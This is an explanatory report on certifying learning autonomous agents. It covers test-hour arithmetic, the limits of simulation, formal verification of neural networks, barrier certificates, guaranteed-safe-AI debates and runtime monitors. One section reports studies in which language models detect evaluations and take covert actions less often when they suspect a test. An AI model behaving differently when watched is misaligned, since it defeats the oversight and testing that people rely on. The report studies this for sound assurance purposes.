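# Evidence other than simulation and testing for certifying autonomous agents that learn

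## What tests and simulations cannot show, and what counts as other evidence

Certification is an authority's formal acceptance that a system meets stated requirements. Aviation regulators certify aircraft before they carry passengers, and similar arrangements exist for railways, nuclear plants and medical devices. The authority never sees everything the system will do. It accepts or rejects a claim, which is a precise statement about the system and the conditions under which that statement holds. It bases this decision on evidence, which consists of the observations, records or proofs offered to support the claim. For most machines, much of that evidence comes from tests and simulations.

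A learning agent chooses its own actions and acquired its behaviour through training, so nobody wrote down what it should do in each situation. In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems*, a study for NASA, Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues (2015) attributed the difficulty of certifying such systems in civil aviation to the existing process, which assumes that engineers completely specify a system's correct behaviour and verify it before the system operates. A trained neural network fits that assumption badly, especially if it continues training in service.

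A manufacturer might claim that its drone for inspecting bridges and pylons collides less than once in 100,000 flight hours. The drone uses a neural network trained to steer around obstacles using camera images and range readings. The claim means little without an operating domain, the set of conditions (places, weather, tasks, other actors) in which it applies, such as daylight with moderate wind and no other aircraft nearby. The agent may be frozen, meaning that it stopped learning before deployment, or continuing, meaning that the network still adjusts itself in the field. A claim about a continuing agent has to cover whatever the agent becomes, rather than one fixed network.

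### The arithmetic of failure-free testing

The obvious way to support the manufacturer's claim is to fly the drone for a long time and count collisions, which raises the question of how long is enough.

If collisions occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that the drone flies T hours without one is e^(−λT). Butler and Finelli derived the same form for software in general in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They showed that if each input has a small fixed chance of causing a failure, and inputs arrive at a steady rate, the exponential curve very closely approximates the probability of survival. For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a drone that collides on average once per 100,000 hours would have at most a 5% chance of completing it without a collision. Setting e^(−λT)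 equal to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3/λ. For the drone, that is about 300,000 collision-free hours, or 34 years of continuous flight for one aircraft and 125 days for a hundred.

The 95% means that a drone that fails to meet the claim would pass the test no more than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which would also depend on what the tester had reason to believe beforehand. A drone that is better than the claim can still fail. One that collides only once in 200,000 hours, half the claimed rate, has about a 22% chance of completing 300,000 hours without a collision. To have a 90% chance of passing, a drone would need a true rate of about one collision in 2.8 million hours. If a single collision does occur, the tester can continue, but the total requirement rises to about 474,000 hours.

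Butler and Finelli worked with much stricter targets. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, they calculated that a tester running one copy should expect to wait 10^10 hours, more than a million years, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait was still 114 years.

They also considered a shortcut, the reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the intervals between failures as programmers find and remove bugs. They applied one such model to six experimental programs and estimated that finding the last bug that kept a program from meeting the target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

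Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, similarly argued that nobody could demonstrate that a civil airliner meets the requirement of fewer than 10^-9 catastrophic failure conditions per hour. They did not think the requirement itself absurd, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. In debugging data from a command and control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the cumulative testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults appear early and programmers remove them, leaving many rare ones. Each of these takes more testing to find, and removing it improves reliability less.

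Kalra and Paddock (2016) brought the same arithmetic to a wide public by applying it to self-driving cars. In *Driving to Safety*, they calculated that a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, at 95% confidence, that it matched the American human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

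These results do not quite settle the drone's case, because Butler and Finelli reserved the word "ultrareliability" for failure rates below 10^-7 per hour, and the drone's target of 10^-5 is in the range they called moderate. A rich manufacturer with one frozen network could fly the hours needed to test for that rate. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues more generally that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case, though probably not practical in every case, and that an engineer who ignores it where it is possible may miss chances to reduce risk. The drone's problem is that the hours count only under assumptions that learning agents tend to break, not that too many hours are needed.

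The calculation assumes a constant failure rate, which requires an agent that doesn't change. Littlewood and Strigini explained why a repaired program has to repeat all or nearly all of its testing. A repair can introduce a new fault, and the possible damage from a bad repair has no upper limit, so confidence returns only after a long run without failures with the repair in place. Earlier test hours keep some value if the developer can show that the change didn't affect the old behaviour. An engineer can sometimes show this for conventional code by pointing to the few lines that differ, but it is much harder after retraining, which can shift weights throughout a network. If the hundred-drone fleet needs 125 days per demonstration and the manufacturer ships a new network every quarter, the fleet never finishes a demonstration. The problem is worse for a continuing agent, because its failure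 rate can drift during the test. Butler and Finelli noted that a rate that varies with time needs even more testing, since the tester must estimate it separately at each point of interest.

Littlewood and Strigini stressed that test cases must be statistically representative of the inputs the system will meet in operation, and that nobody knew how to convert reliability measured in one environment into reliability in another. A clean record over motorway bridges in summer, for example, supports a claim only about those conditions.

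### Why simulation moves the doubt

A hundred computers, each running a simulated drone at a hundred times real speed, can complete 300,000 flight hours in 30 hours, and can do so again for every new version. The National Research Council's *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014) suggested that simulators could put some systems through millions of scenarios to give safety estimates a statistical basis. The report's committee also called for methods "beyond input-output testing" for adaptive systems, reasoning that faster computers alone could not keep up with the exponential growth in possible behaviours and configurations.

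A simulation run without collisions bounds only the simulated drone's collision rate. To apply that bound to the real drone, the manufacturer must argue that the simulator contains every important cause of real collisions, at about the right frequency. Suppose the simulator renders thin cables badly against a low sun, and that this situation causes one real collision per 50,000 hours. The real drone's collision rate is then twice the claimed limit, and no amount of simulated flying will reveal it. Real flights could in principle rule out such omissions, but showing directly that the missing causes together contribute less than one collision per 100,000 hours takes about 300,000 real hours, as many as in the original calculation.

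Engineers check the simulator against common events, such as sensor noise, response to gusts and distances at closest approach. If those agree, it is reasonable to trust the simulator more. But concluding that it also gets rare events right takes an argument about physics and modelling, and the number of simulated hours adds nothing to that argument. The problem can be worse when the agent was also trained in the simulator, as is common, because it may have learned to depend on the simulator's errors. Tests in the same simulator will then make that dependence look like skill.

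Simulation is still very good at finding failures, because a single simulated crash with a plausible cause is worth investigating even if the simulator is flawed. It is much weaker as proof that failures are absent.

### When an agent can tell that it is in a test

Capable models add a difficulty that did not arise for the software covered by the classic papers on reliability. The calculations in those papers assume that test hours are a fair sample of hours in use. If an agent can tell testing from use and behaves differently in each, a test without failures bounds only the failure rate during testing, however long the test runs.

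The best-known measurements come from large language models, the systems behind chatbots and many software agents. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from evaluations and some from real use, and asked models to judge which were which. The score was the probability that a model gave a randomly chosen evaluation a higher "this is a test" rating than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing scores 0.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. Models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary chat, which is a problem for certifying agents.

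A model that can tell a test from real use when a researcher asks may not act on that knowledge. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) examined behaviour more directly. The researchers trained OpenAI models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and the rate of such actions by the model o3 across their test suite fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and the researchers found causal evidence that this awareness lowered the rate of covert actions and that its absence raised it. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to the test setting, but it is hard to say how much, and the size of the effect in one test suite does not carry over to another. Stronger models have since replaced the ones in both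 studies, and they are probably no worse at recognising a test.

The drone's manufacturer probably does not need to worry that the drone will reason about its evaluators, because a small network that maps images to steering commands has no evident means of doing so. The network can still respond to whatever distinguishes the test range from the field, such as padded obstacles or unusually clean backgrounds, and this can skew the test results in a similar way. Reasoning about evaluators becomes a serious concern if the manufacturer uses a general-purpose model to plan the missions. More realistic tests help in both cases, but even when testers can find no cue that distinguishes the test from the field, the agent may still find one.

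### The US Defense Department's search for alternate evidence

The American military faced the general problem early because it wanted to field autonomous vehicles and had no accepted way to certify them. The US Department of Defense's *Technology Investment Strategy 2015-2018* (2015), written by a working group of the department's research laboratories and test organisations, describes a future in which developers generate "alternate evidence" in addition to the evidence from modelling, simulation and testing.

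The group named four challenges:

- **State-space explosion.** The number of situations and possible decisions grows exponentially, so no one can search or test them all.
- **Unpredictable environments.** Autonomous systems are useful because they can work in conditions nobody tested, including among other actors who respond to what the system does.
- **Emergent behaviour.** Interactions between systems, or between small factors inside one system, can produce effects that no designer intended.
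- **Human-machine communication.** Operators need grounds for relying on the system when exhaustive testing can no longer give them any.

Its five goals follow the life cycle of a system. Developers should write requirements precise enough for mathematical analysis and state their assumptions about the environment. They should design for certification, with traceable evidence at each level of the design and proofs where possible. They should accumulate and reuse results from early research through to operational trials. They should build in mechanisms that monitor the running system and bring it back to safe behaviour. Finally, they should assemble all of this into an assurance case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a claim holds in a stated setting.

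The last goal rested on an explicit assumption that "no one method for verification and validation will be adequate" for future autonomous systems. The Department of Defense group offered this as a premise for research, and its strategy does not demonstrate it. The group did point out that nobody exhaustively tests ordinary safety-critical software, which answers the objection that it might seem reckless to let an autonomous system operate without such testing. Confidence in ordinary software already comes partly from quality steps, checklists and verification practices. On this view, certifiers have always relied on other evidence but have mostly left the argument for it implicit. The group also imagined agents building up precedent through past performance, as in case law. This idea is close to evidence-based licensure, in which an agent earns wider permissions from its record.

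Ten years later, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025) again states that no single method can produce enough evidence, but it gives more practical advice on how to combine several. It recommends that test teams join while the requirements are still being written. They should begin with single components, such as a detector and the camera that feeds it, and run very large numbers of fast, simplified simulations to find where performance starts to break down. They should then concentrate slow, accurate tests on those borderline conditions, because they learn little from cases the agent is certain to pass or fail. When the two disagree, the team should usually suspect the simulation, correct it and repeat the cycle.

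The department states plainly that simulation complements live testing and does not replace it. Methods that can examine huge numbers of circumstances rely on simplifying assumptions that make them less accurate, while the most accurate trials are too slow and expensive to cover many of them. For an autonomous system, the possible combinations of weather, terrain, clutter and other actors could easily number in the billions or trillions.

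When an agent keeps learning after it is fielded, test results show only how it behaved when it was tested. The guidebook calls this "dynamic learning" and describes such systems as not yet widespread. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable, yet it could spoil the vehicle's performance on any brown terrain. Such systems may also lose their training for rare but important situations because those situations never come up in everyday use. The Department of Defense therefore wants validation to continue after fielding.

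Its most debatable advice is to accept weaker evidence about the agent when a validated onboard monitor can block unsafe actions. This is sensible if the monitor can detect every kind of danger that matters and has time to respond. Otherwise, it only moves the burden of proof from the agent to the monitor. The department does not claim that its methods, taken together, are enough to guarantee success.

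### Where testing stops and other evidence begins

A test, whether in the field or in a simulator, samples an agent's behaviour in situations set up for the purpose. "Other evidence" here means evidence obtained in any other way, and each kind rests on different assumptions.

| Kind of evidence | What it does | What it might offer for the drone | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test or simulation | Samples staged behaviour | 300,000 collision-free hours | The sample resembles real use |
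| Formal verification | Proves that a mathematical model of the system satisfies a specification for every input in a stated set | For every range reading in a given set, the network never commands a turn towards the obstacle | The model and the specification match reality |
| Runtime assurance | Uses a simpler, trusted part to watch an untrusted part and take over before it breaks a limit | A basic controller stops the drone whenever an obstacle comes too close | The monitor senses the danger in time and the fallback works |
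| Process evidence | Records how developers built and trained the system | Data sources, training runs, reviews and known defects | The records are honest, and good process leads to good behaviour |
| White-box evidence | Examines weights, internal activations or written reasoning | Signs that the network responds to obstacles and not to background | The examiner interprets the internals correctly |
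| Service history | Records exposure and failures in real use | Hours flown and collisions reported by customers | Reports are complete, and future use resembles past use |

Several of these distinctions are not sharp. A proof about the drone uses a model of its dynamics and sensors, just as a simulation does, and a wrong model undermines both. Within that model, the proof also covers the cases between the points a simulation samples, which removes the sampling problem but not the fidelity problem.

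Service history is the closest of these to testing. The same statistical formula applies to 300,000 collision-free hours with paying customers as to 300,000 hours on a test range, but the hours with customers come from actual use and give an agent fewer artificial cues. The drawbacks are that failures hurt real people and that the evidence arrives only after someone has allowed the drone to fly. Runtime assurance also fits awkwardly on the list, because a monitor is part of the machine and changes what the machine does. The evidence is the argument that the monitor works, which itself draws on proofs and tests.

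The last column matters more than the labels. Evidence from different rows can still fail together, for instance if a proof and a simulator share the same faulty model of the wind. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining different sources of evidence raises the level of dependability one can validate, but not by enough to solve the problem. They were considering targets ten thousand times stricter than the drone's, so their conclusion does not settle this case, but it does mean that anyone who assumes more evidence always makes a stronger case has to justify that assumption.

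All of this evidence concerns trustworthiness, which is different from trust. The Department of Defense treats trustworthiness as a feature of the system that evaluators can measure more or less objectively: whether it performs well, safely, securely and reliably, and whether people can understand and control it. Trust is a state of mind, which the 2015 working group defined as depending on people's perception and experience of a system. The group warned that too much trust leads to abuse of automation and too little to disuse. Trust and trustworthiness can easily differ. An operator who has watched the drone fly for 1,000 hours without a collision will probably trust it. But by the arithmetic above, those hours show with 95% confidence only that it collides less than about once in 333 hours, a claim 300 times weaker than the manufacturer's.

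## Mathematical proofs about the learned component

To verify a neural network formally, an engineer picks a set of inputs, defines which outputs are acceptable, and tries to prove that every input in the set produces an acceptable output. For the drone, the property to prove might be that it never turns towards something less than three metres ahead. A program called a verifier returns a proof, a counterexample (an input that breaks the property), or no answer if it runs out of time or its estimates are too loose.

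### How the proof works on a toy network

A typical network alternates weighted sums with a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that standard linear programming could handle the weighted sums alone. The ReLUs make verification difficult because the rule each one follows depends on the sign of its input.

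The network y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 1, computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1. The way to look for a proof of this that takes the least computation is interval bound propagation, which passes ranges through the network step by step. Since x and −x both lie between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1. Adding the two ranges shows that y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y never exceeds 1, because the calculation doesn't use the fact that x and −x cannot both be positive.

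Case splitting recovers the lost fact. If x is between 0 and 1, then ReLU(−x) is zero and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then ReLU(x) is zero and y is again at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so they prove the property.

The verifier can also bound this network's output without splitting, which takes less computation. Between −1 and 1, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line (z + 1)/2, which joins its endpoints. Substituting the line for each ReLU gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2 = 1. The x terms cancel because the verifier carried formulas through the network instead of numbers. In a deeper network, the gap between each ReLU and its line loosens the bound at every layer, so the verifier usually has to split as well.

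Splitting takes a lot of computation because each ReLU whose input could have either sign doubles the number of cases. With n such ReLUs there are 2^n cases, so 300 of them give about 2 × 10^90. Verifiers work in practice because good bounds settle the sign of many ReLUs in advance, but no known method avoids the growth in general. A set of test problems for verifiers, designed by Edoardo Manino, illustrates why. It encodes logical formulas as ReLU networks, so that a network breaks its specification exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore quickly decide whether any such formula can be satisfied, and most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can do this.

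### From ACAS Xu to the 2026 competition

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system that issues turn advisories to unmanned aircraft. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022) recounts that the system's designers calculated the advisories in advance and stored them in a very large table, and that a later proposal compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 neural networks. Each network has 300 ReLUs and selects one of five advisories, from a strong left turn to "clear of conflict".

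Guy Katz and colleagues built a solver for these networks and described it in *Reluplex* (2017). It could analyse networks about ten times larger than earlier methods. The solver extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method of linear programming. According to *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), the solver temporarily allows mismatches between a ReLU's input and output, repairs them as it goes, and splits into cases only when it must. One of the properties they checked was that the network commands a turn if an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

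The first runs took between seconds and days, and some never finished. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that by 2026 several verifiers could settle every question, taking less than two minutes on each. The property holds in 139 of the 186 combinations of network and property and fails in the other 47. The software company MathWorks now offers the exercise as a tutorial, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN*.

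The competition is the best available measure of the field. In 2025, eight teams took part, and the main track had 16 groups of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, 13 tools competed on 24 groups containing 3,373 questions. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds like those above with splitting, and runs on graphics processors. It settled 3,164 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple baseline tool settled 46%.

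These results for the winner, from Ladner and colleagues, show how much the difficulty varies:

| Problem | Size of network (parameters) | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advisories | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Stability of a simplified quadrotor | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Room objects seen from a slightly moved camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 93 | 6 | 1 |
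| Photographs with altered pixels (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, networks with two-valued weights | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The difficulty of a proof depends less on the number of parameters than on how many activation functions can change their behaviour within the chosen set of inputs, and how hard those functions are to analyse. The winner proved all 18 properties of a network with 138 million parameters but left open more than a third of the questions about transformers roughly two thousand times smaller. Those transformers had only two or three layers, and their designers had already simplified them to make verification easier. The language models that might plan a drone's missions are transformers with billions of parameters, far larger than any network in the competition.

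The 94% also does not measure how likely a manufacturer's own property is to be provable, because the organisers' problems come from volunteers, some of whom removed the easy questions, and most time limits are a few minutes or less.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this reduces its accuracy. One group of problems uses image classifiers trained in this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. The standard version classified 83.5% of test images correctly. For 66.0% of test images, α,β-CROWN could also prove that no change of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel would alter the correct answer. Another network, used for changes of up to 8 levels, classified 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%. A drone that relied on a camera network with such low accuracy would be easier to certify but probably worse at avoiding pylons.

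### From one network to a flying aircraft

All of these proofs concern a single pass through a network, but a collision results from many passes, with the drone moving between them. To prove that the drone avoids collisions, an engineer has to analyse the closed loop, in which the network's command moves the drone, the movement changes the next sensor reading, and the network computes the next command from that reading.

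Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu loop under assumptions that favoured the system: perfect sensors, instant obedience to every advisory, ideal turns, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They started from all possible collisions, defined as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation at the same altitude, and worked backwards one second at a time. At each step they kept only the earlier positions from which the networks would have issued the command assumed for that step. To make the search finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid. The rounded system would have been safe if every backward path had run out of possible earlier positions, but some paths led back to aircraft that started beyond the system's range of about ten nautical miles. They then refined the grid until they found collisions in the original, unrounded system. They could guarantee safety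 for the rounded system only by restricting the speed of the aircraft that carried it.

The result shows that networks can satisfy most of the properties people have written for them and still fly one aircraft into another. The networks studied were an early prototype, so the result can't be used to judge any product.

More often, engineers work forwards. In reachability analysis, a tool starts with a set of possible states, calculates a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats. The main difficulty is that the calculated sets can also include states the system cannot reach, and this excess accumulates. Suppose that the drone is between 1 and 2 metres from a wall and that at each step its controller covers half the remaining distance. After one step it is between 0.5 and 1 metre away. But a tool that treats distance and step length as independent has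 to allow for a drone 1 metre away taking the longest step, also 1 metre, so it cannot rule out a collision. Better tools keep track of such links by describing sets with shared variables, but the sets still tend to grow with every step, which limits how far ahead a proof can reach.

A certificate avoids looking ahead step by step. It is a function that assigns a number to every state of the system, and whose properties imply safety for all time. The most common kind for collisions is a barrier function B, which must satisfy three conditions:

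- B(s) ≤ 0 for every state s in which the system may start.
- B(s) > 0 for every unsafe state.
- If B(s) ≤ 0, then B(s′) ≤ 0, where s′ is any state that can follow s under the controller.

The system begins at or below zero and no step takes it above zero, so it never reaches an unsafe state.

A drone flying at v metres per second towards a wall d metres away, with brakes that slow it by 4 m/s², has a stopping distance of v²/8 metres. A natural choice is B = v²/8 + 1 − d, the stopping distance plus a one-metre margin, minus the distance to the wall. If the drone starts 10 metres away at 4 m/s, B is −7, as required, and on contact with the wall B is at least 1. Under full braking, each metre flown reduces both the stopping distance and the distance to the wall by one metre, so B stays constant. The last condition therefore holds if the controller brakes fully by the time B reaches zero, apart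 from the delay between control steps, which the margin has to cover.

A Lyapunov function V can be used to prove that a system returns to a target, such as a steady hover. V must be zero at the target and positive elsewhere, and it must decrease at every step until the system reaches the target. If V and the system's motion are continuous and these conditions hold throughout a bounded region where V is below some constant c, a drone that starts in the region stays there and settles at the target.

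Instead of inventing these functions by hand, a developer can train a second network to serve as B or V. Nobody needs to trust the training as long as a verifier checks that the network meets the conditions. In the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues included 12 questions about trained safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables. Three tools settled all 12, finding that six certificates held and six did not.

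The benchmark problem closest to the drone was a Lyapunov function for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Only two tools proved anything about it, but both settled all 80 questions. The benchmark replaced the equations of flight with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to the imitation, not to the equations themselves. None of these systems uses a camera. A certificate covers the whole state space when there are six state variables, but even a modest image has thousands of inputs. Many engineers therefore prefer to prove properties of a small monitor that guards the learned component.

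### Checking the decisions of an agent

Some agents make their decisions with an explicit program, separate from the networks that process images. Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call such a program a rational agent if its designers structured it around beliefs, goals and intentions, which are stored values that the program reads and updates. This structure matters for certification because a regulator may care why a system acted as well as what it did. A car that speeds because it has stored the wrong limit has a different fault from one that speeds because its program selected speeding as the best way to avoid an accident.

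Engineers can examine a program like this by model checking, which explores every state the program can reach. Suppose the drone's mission program stores three yes-or-no beliefs (obstacle near, battery low, radio link lost) and has four modes (inspect, hold, return, land), which gives it at most 32 states. A model checker follows every transition among them and either confirms a rule, such as "never start an inspection while believing that the battery is low", or prints a sequence of events that breaks it. Each further belief doubles the maximum number of states, to more than four billion with 30 beliefs, so model checkers rely on compact representations and simplified versions of the program.

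The result is a proof that the program never chooses an action that is wrong according to its own beliefs. If the battery sensor is faulty, the drone can obey every verified rule and still crash. The method also needs an explicit decision program. A language model that plans missions has no short list of beliefs and rules for a model checker to explore, although the manufacturer could place a checkable program between the planner and the motors.

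### Where a valid proof can still mislead

**The specification has to capture what people want.** A drone that flies straight on into the pylon satisfies the property from the beginning of this section, that the drone never turns towards a nearby obstacle. This omission is easy to spot and repair, but others are harder. Leahy, Asgari and colleagues (2024), in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems*, point out that people expect a human decision-maker to act reasonably, and that what is obviously reasonable to a person is very hard to write down as requirements for a machine. They also note that a target such as a maximum accident rate must first be broken down into separate requirements for sensing, deciding and acting, and that someone must then show that meeting these requirements achieves the target. Existing standards offer limited help, since in 2020, according to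 Fisher and colleagues, they could not be turned into formal specifications that a tool could check.

The problem is acute for cameras because nobody can write a formula for the set of all images that contain a cable. Researchers usually verify something easier. In the competition's problems about moved cameras, the camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by about a quarter of a thousandth of a degree. A drone in a light breeze constantly exceeds both. Other problems attach the network to an image generator, a second network that draws the scene from a few numbers, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The verifier can then cover every image that the generator produces for a range of distances. This set is much more meaningful, but the proof depends on the generator drawing everything that matters in the real scene.

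**The model of the world has to be right.** The barrier function above assumes that the drone can brake at 4 m/s². At 8 m/s, it allows the drone to come within 9 metres of the wall before braking. If a tailwind reduces the real braking to 3 m/s², the drone needs 10.7 metres to stop and hits the wall at about 3 m/s, even though the proof contains no errors. Engineers can guard against this by proving the property for a range of braking strengths, but only if they recognise that braking strength can vary. Leahy and colleagues observe that unknown aspects of an environment cannot be modelled, and that the agent itself may change its surroundings. They add that proofs about perception, decisions and control use different concepts, so combining them into a claim about the whole system is a separate research problem.

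**The proof has to cover the arithmetic on the device.** Many verifiers reason about exact real numbers, but computers round. In common 32-bit arithmetic, starting with 100,000,000, adding 1 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, but subtracting 100,000,000 and then adding 1 gives 1. Two chips that add the same network's terms in different orders can therefore produce slightly different outputs. When an output is close to the limit a property sets, that difference can determine whether the property holds.

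The competition's organisers have struggled with this. Earlier editions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could in principle count as right. The 2026 rules required a counterexample's input to meet the specification exactly. The organisers then ran it through one fixed version of standard software and allowed output errors of up to 0.0001, but did not let such borderline cases overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that no rule of this kind can settle borderline cases independently of the software that runs the network. The gap may be larger for the drone, because manufacturers often compress a network's weights to 8-bit numbers for a small onboard chip, which produces a different function from the one they trained. They can verify the compressed network directly,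 or prove the property with a margin and show separately that errors from compression and rounding never exceed that margin.

The verifier has to be sound, meaning that it never claims to have proved something false. A certifier cannot take this for granted. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a valid counterexample, even though a wrong answer lost 15 times as many points as a right one earned. One unfinished tool gave 955 such answers, which its developer blamed on a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples. The other seven tools gave 180 in total, including 94 from NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, and one from the winner. These figures combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, and only false proofs would mislead a certifier into accepting an unsafe network.

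False proofs are also harder to catch than false counterexamples. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a bare claim of proof can't be refuted until someone finds a counterexample. On the questions about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 and received full marks, while the overall winner managed 123. ACT may use a better method for transformers. But the designers of those questions warned that the set might not expose an unsound tool, because they had removed most questions with findable counterexamples. ACT also gave ten wrong answers elsewhere in the competition.

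The organisers have responded by adding problems whose answers they know in advance and networks with counterexamples hidden from the usual search methods. The hidden counterexamples accounted for the winner's one penalty and eight of NeuralSAT's. A more lasting remedy is to make verifiers write out their proofs in full, so that a much simpler program can check each step. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a long-term goal for the competition. Such checking would matter more as people stop writing the verifiers themselves. The 2026 runner-up, Vibecheck, received no penalties, and its developers produced it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

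### What a proof does for a claimed collision rate

The manufacturer claims a rate of less than one collision per 100,000 hours, and a proof does not produce a rate by itself. If a complete proof covered the closed loop, the drone could collide only when one of the premises was false, so its collision rate could be no higher than the rate at which the premises fail. Suppose that gusts stronger than the model allows occur once in 20,000 hours. The drone then meets five of them, on average, in 100,000 hours, and the claim holds only if fewer than one in five ends in a collision. To show that, the manufacturer needs weather records and tests in strong wind. This takes less work than flying 300,000 hours without a collision, but it covers only the failure that somebody listed. A premise that is false from the beginning, such as a wrong specification, has no hourly failure rate, so an assessor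 can only judge how probable the error is. The same idea is behind calling a component "possibly perfect", which means that there is some probability that it never fails.

Proofs have an advantage over flight hours when an agent changes. A proof about the old network doesn't cover a new one, because the weights are different. But if the network is as small as those of ACAS Xu, a computer can attempt every proof again in hours or less, whereas the hundred-drone fleet needs 125 days to accumulate its flight hours. An agent that keeps learning could in principle re-verify itself after each update and reject any update that fails. Leahy and colleagues consider such systems an ambitious goal, and note that someone would then have to verify the part that does the re-verifying. The specification and the world model also need periodic review, since rerunning the proofs repeats any mistakes in either.

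### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending this style of argument from small controllers to AI systems in general. The approach has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces an auditable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be probabilistic, for example that the chance of harm is below some limit. The closed-loop proofs above already have this form. The new aim is to build world models for far wider settings, with AI systems doing much of the modelling and proving and people reviewing the results.

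Critics object that nobody can supply an adequate world model or specification for an open setting. A model of an inspection flight would need to include cables, birds, children with kites and anything else that might appear near a bridge. A model for a general assistant that writes emails and spends money would need to include how people react, and the specification would need to define harm mathematically. The problems that Leahy and colleagues describe for robots, unknown unknowns and the difficulty of defining reasonable behaviour, get worse as the setting widens. These critics consider the proof easier to produce than the model and specification, and they argue that calling the result a guarantee encourages people to forget its assumptions.

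A supporter can answer that a world model does not have to predict everything. The modellers can let the wind speed take any value up to 15 m/s and require a proof of safety for all of them. This works for quantities they know about and can bound, but not for a cable they left out of the model. It can also be too restrictive, because a drone that must be provably safe in every possible encounter with a bird may never be allowed to take off.

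The better reply is that tests and simulations also depend on assumptions about the world, usually unstated ones, while a formal model at least states them so that critics can challenge them. That seems right, and it is a good reason to write the model down, but a written model can still be false. The disagreement is therefore about how narrow a setting has to be before people can check its model against reality. A warehouse with fixed shelves and no people may well be narrow enough. The open air around a bridge is doubtful, and the internet, where a general assistant would operate, seems out of reach for now.

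Another reply is to prove properties of programs that the network writes, rather than of the network itself. Max Tegmark, a physicist and co-author of the 2024 proposal, argued in the talk *Provably Safe AI* that people should stop assuming they will deploy powerful neural networks directly. The networks could instead write ordinary programs, each with a proof that it meets its specification, and people would deploy those programs. The network's trustworthiness would hardly matter, because a simple checker would reject any false proof. Vojdani (2026) notes in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Proving*, a set of university slides, that language-model agents make things up, while formal verification produces machine-checkable proofs but takes a lot of modelling work.

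This route has made the most visible progress. Tegmark reported success rates of 27% in Lean, 44% in Rust and 82% in Dafny, three languages in which a programmer can write code together with machine-checked proofs. He expected the figures to improve quickly, and said that his collaborators were verifying the messaging app Signal. Such software suits the method because much of what its specification must describe happens inside a computer. The same approach could give the drone a proved mission program and perhaps a proved flight controller. The drone would still need a network to notice a thin cable against a low sun, and to prove anything about how well the network does this, someone would have to define mathematically what a cable looks like.

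## Guarantees enforced while the agent runs

Runtime assurance can limit the consequences when a drone's neural network misses a thin cable, even if engineers don't understand the network and can't prove that it detects every cable. A monitor checks the drone's situation many times a second and hands control to a simple braking program if a collision is getting close.

### The Simplex design

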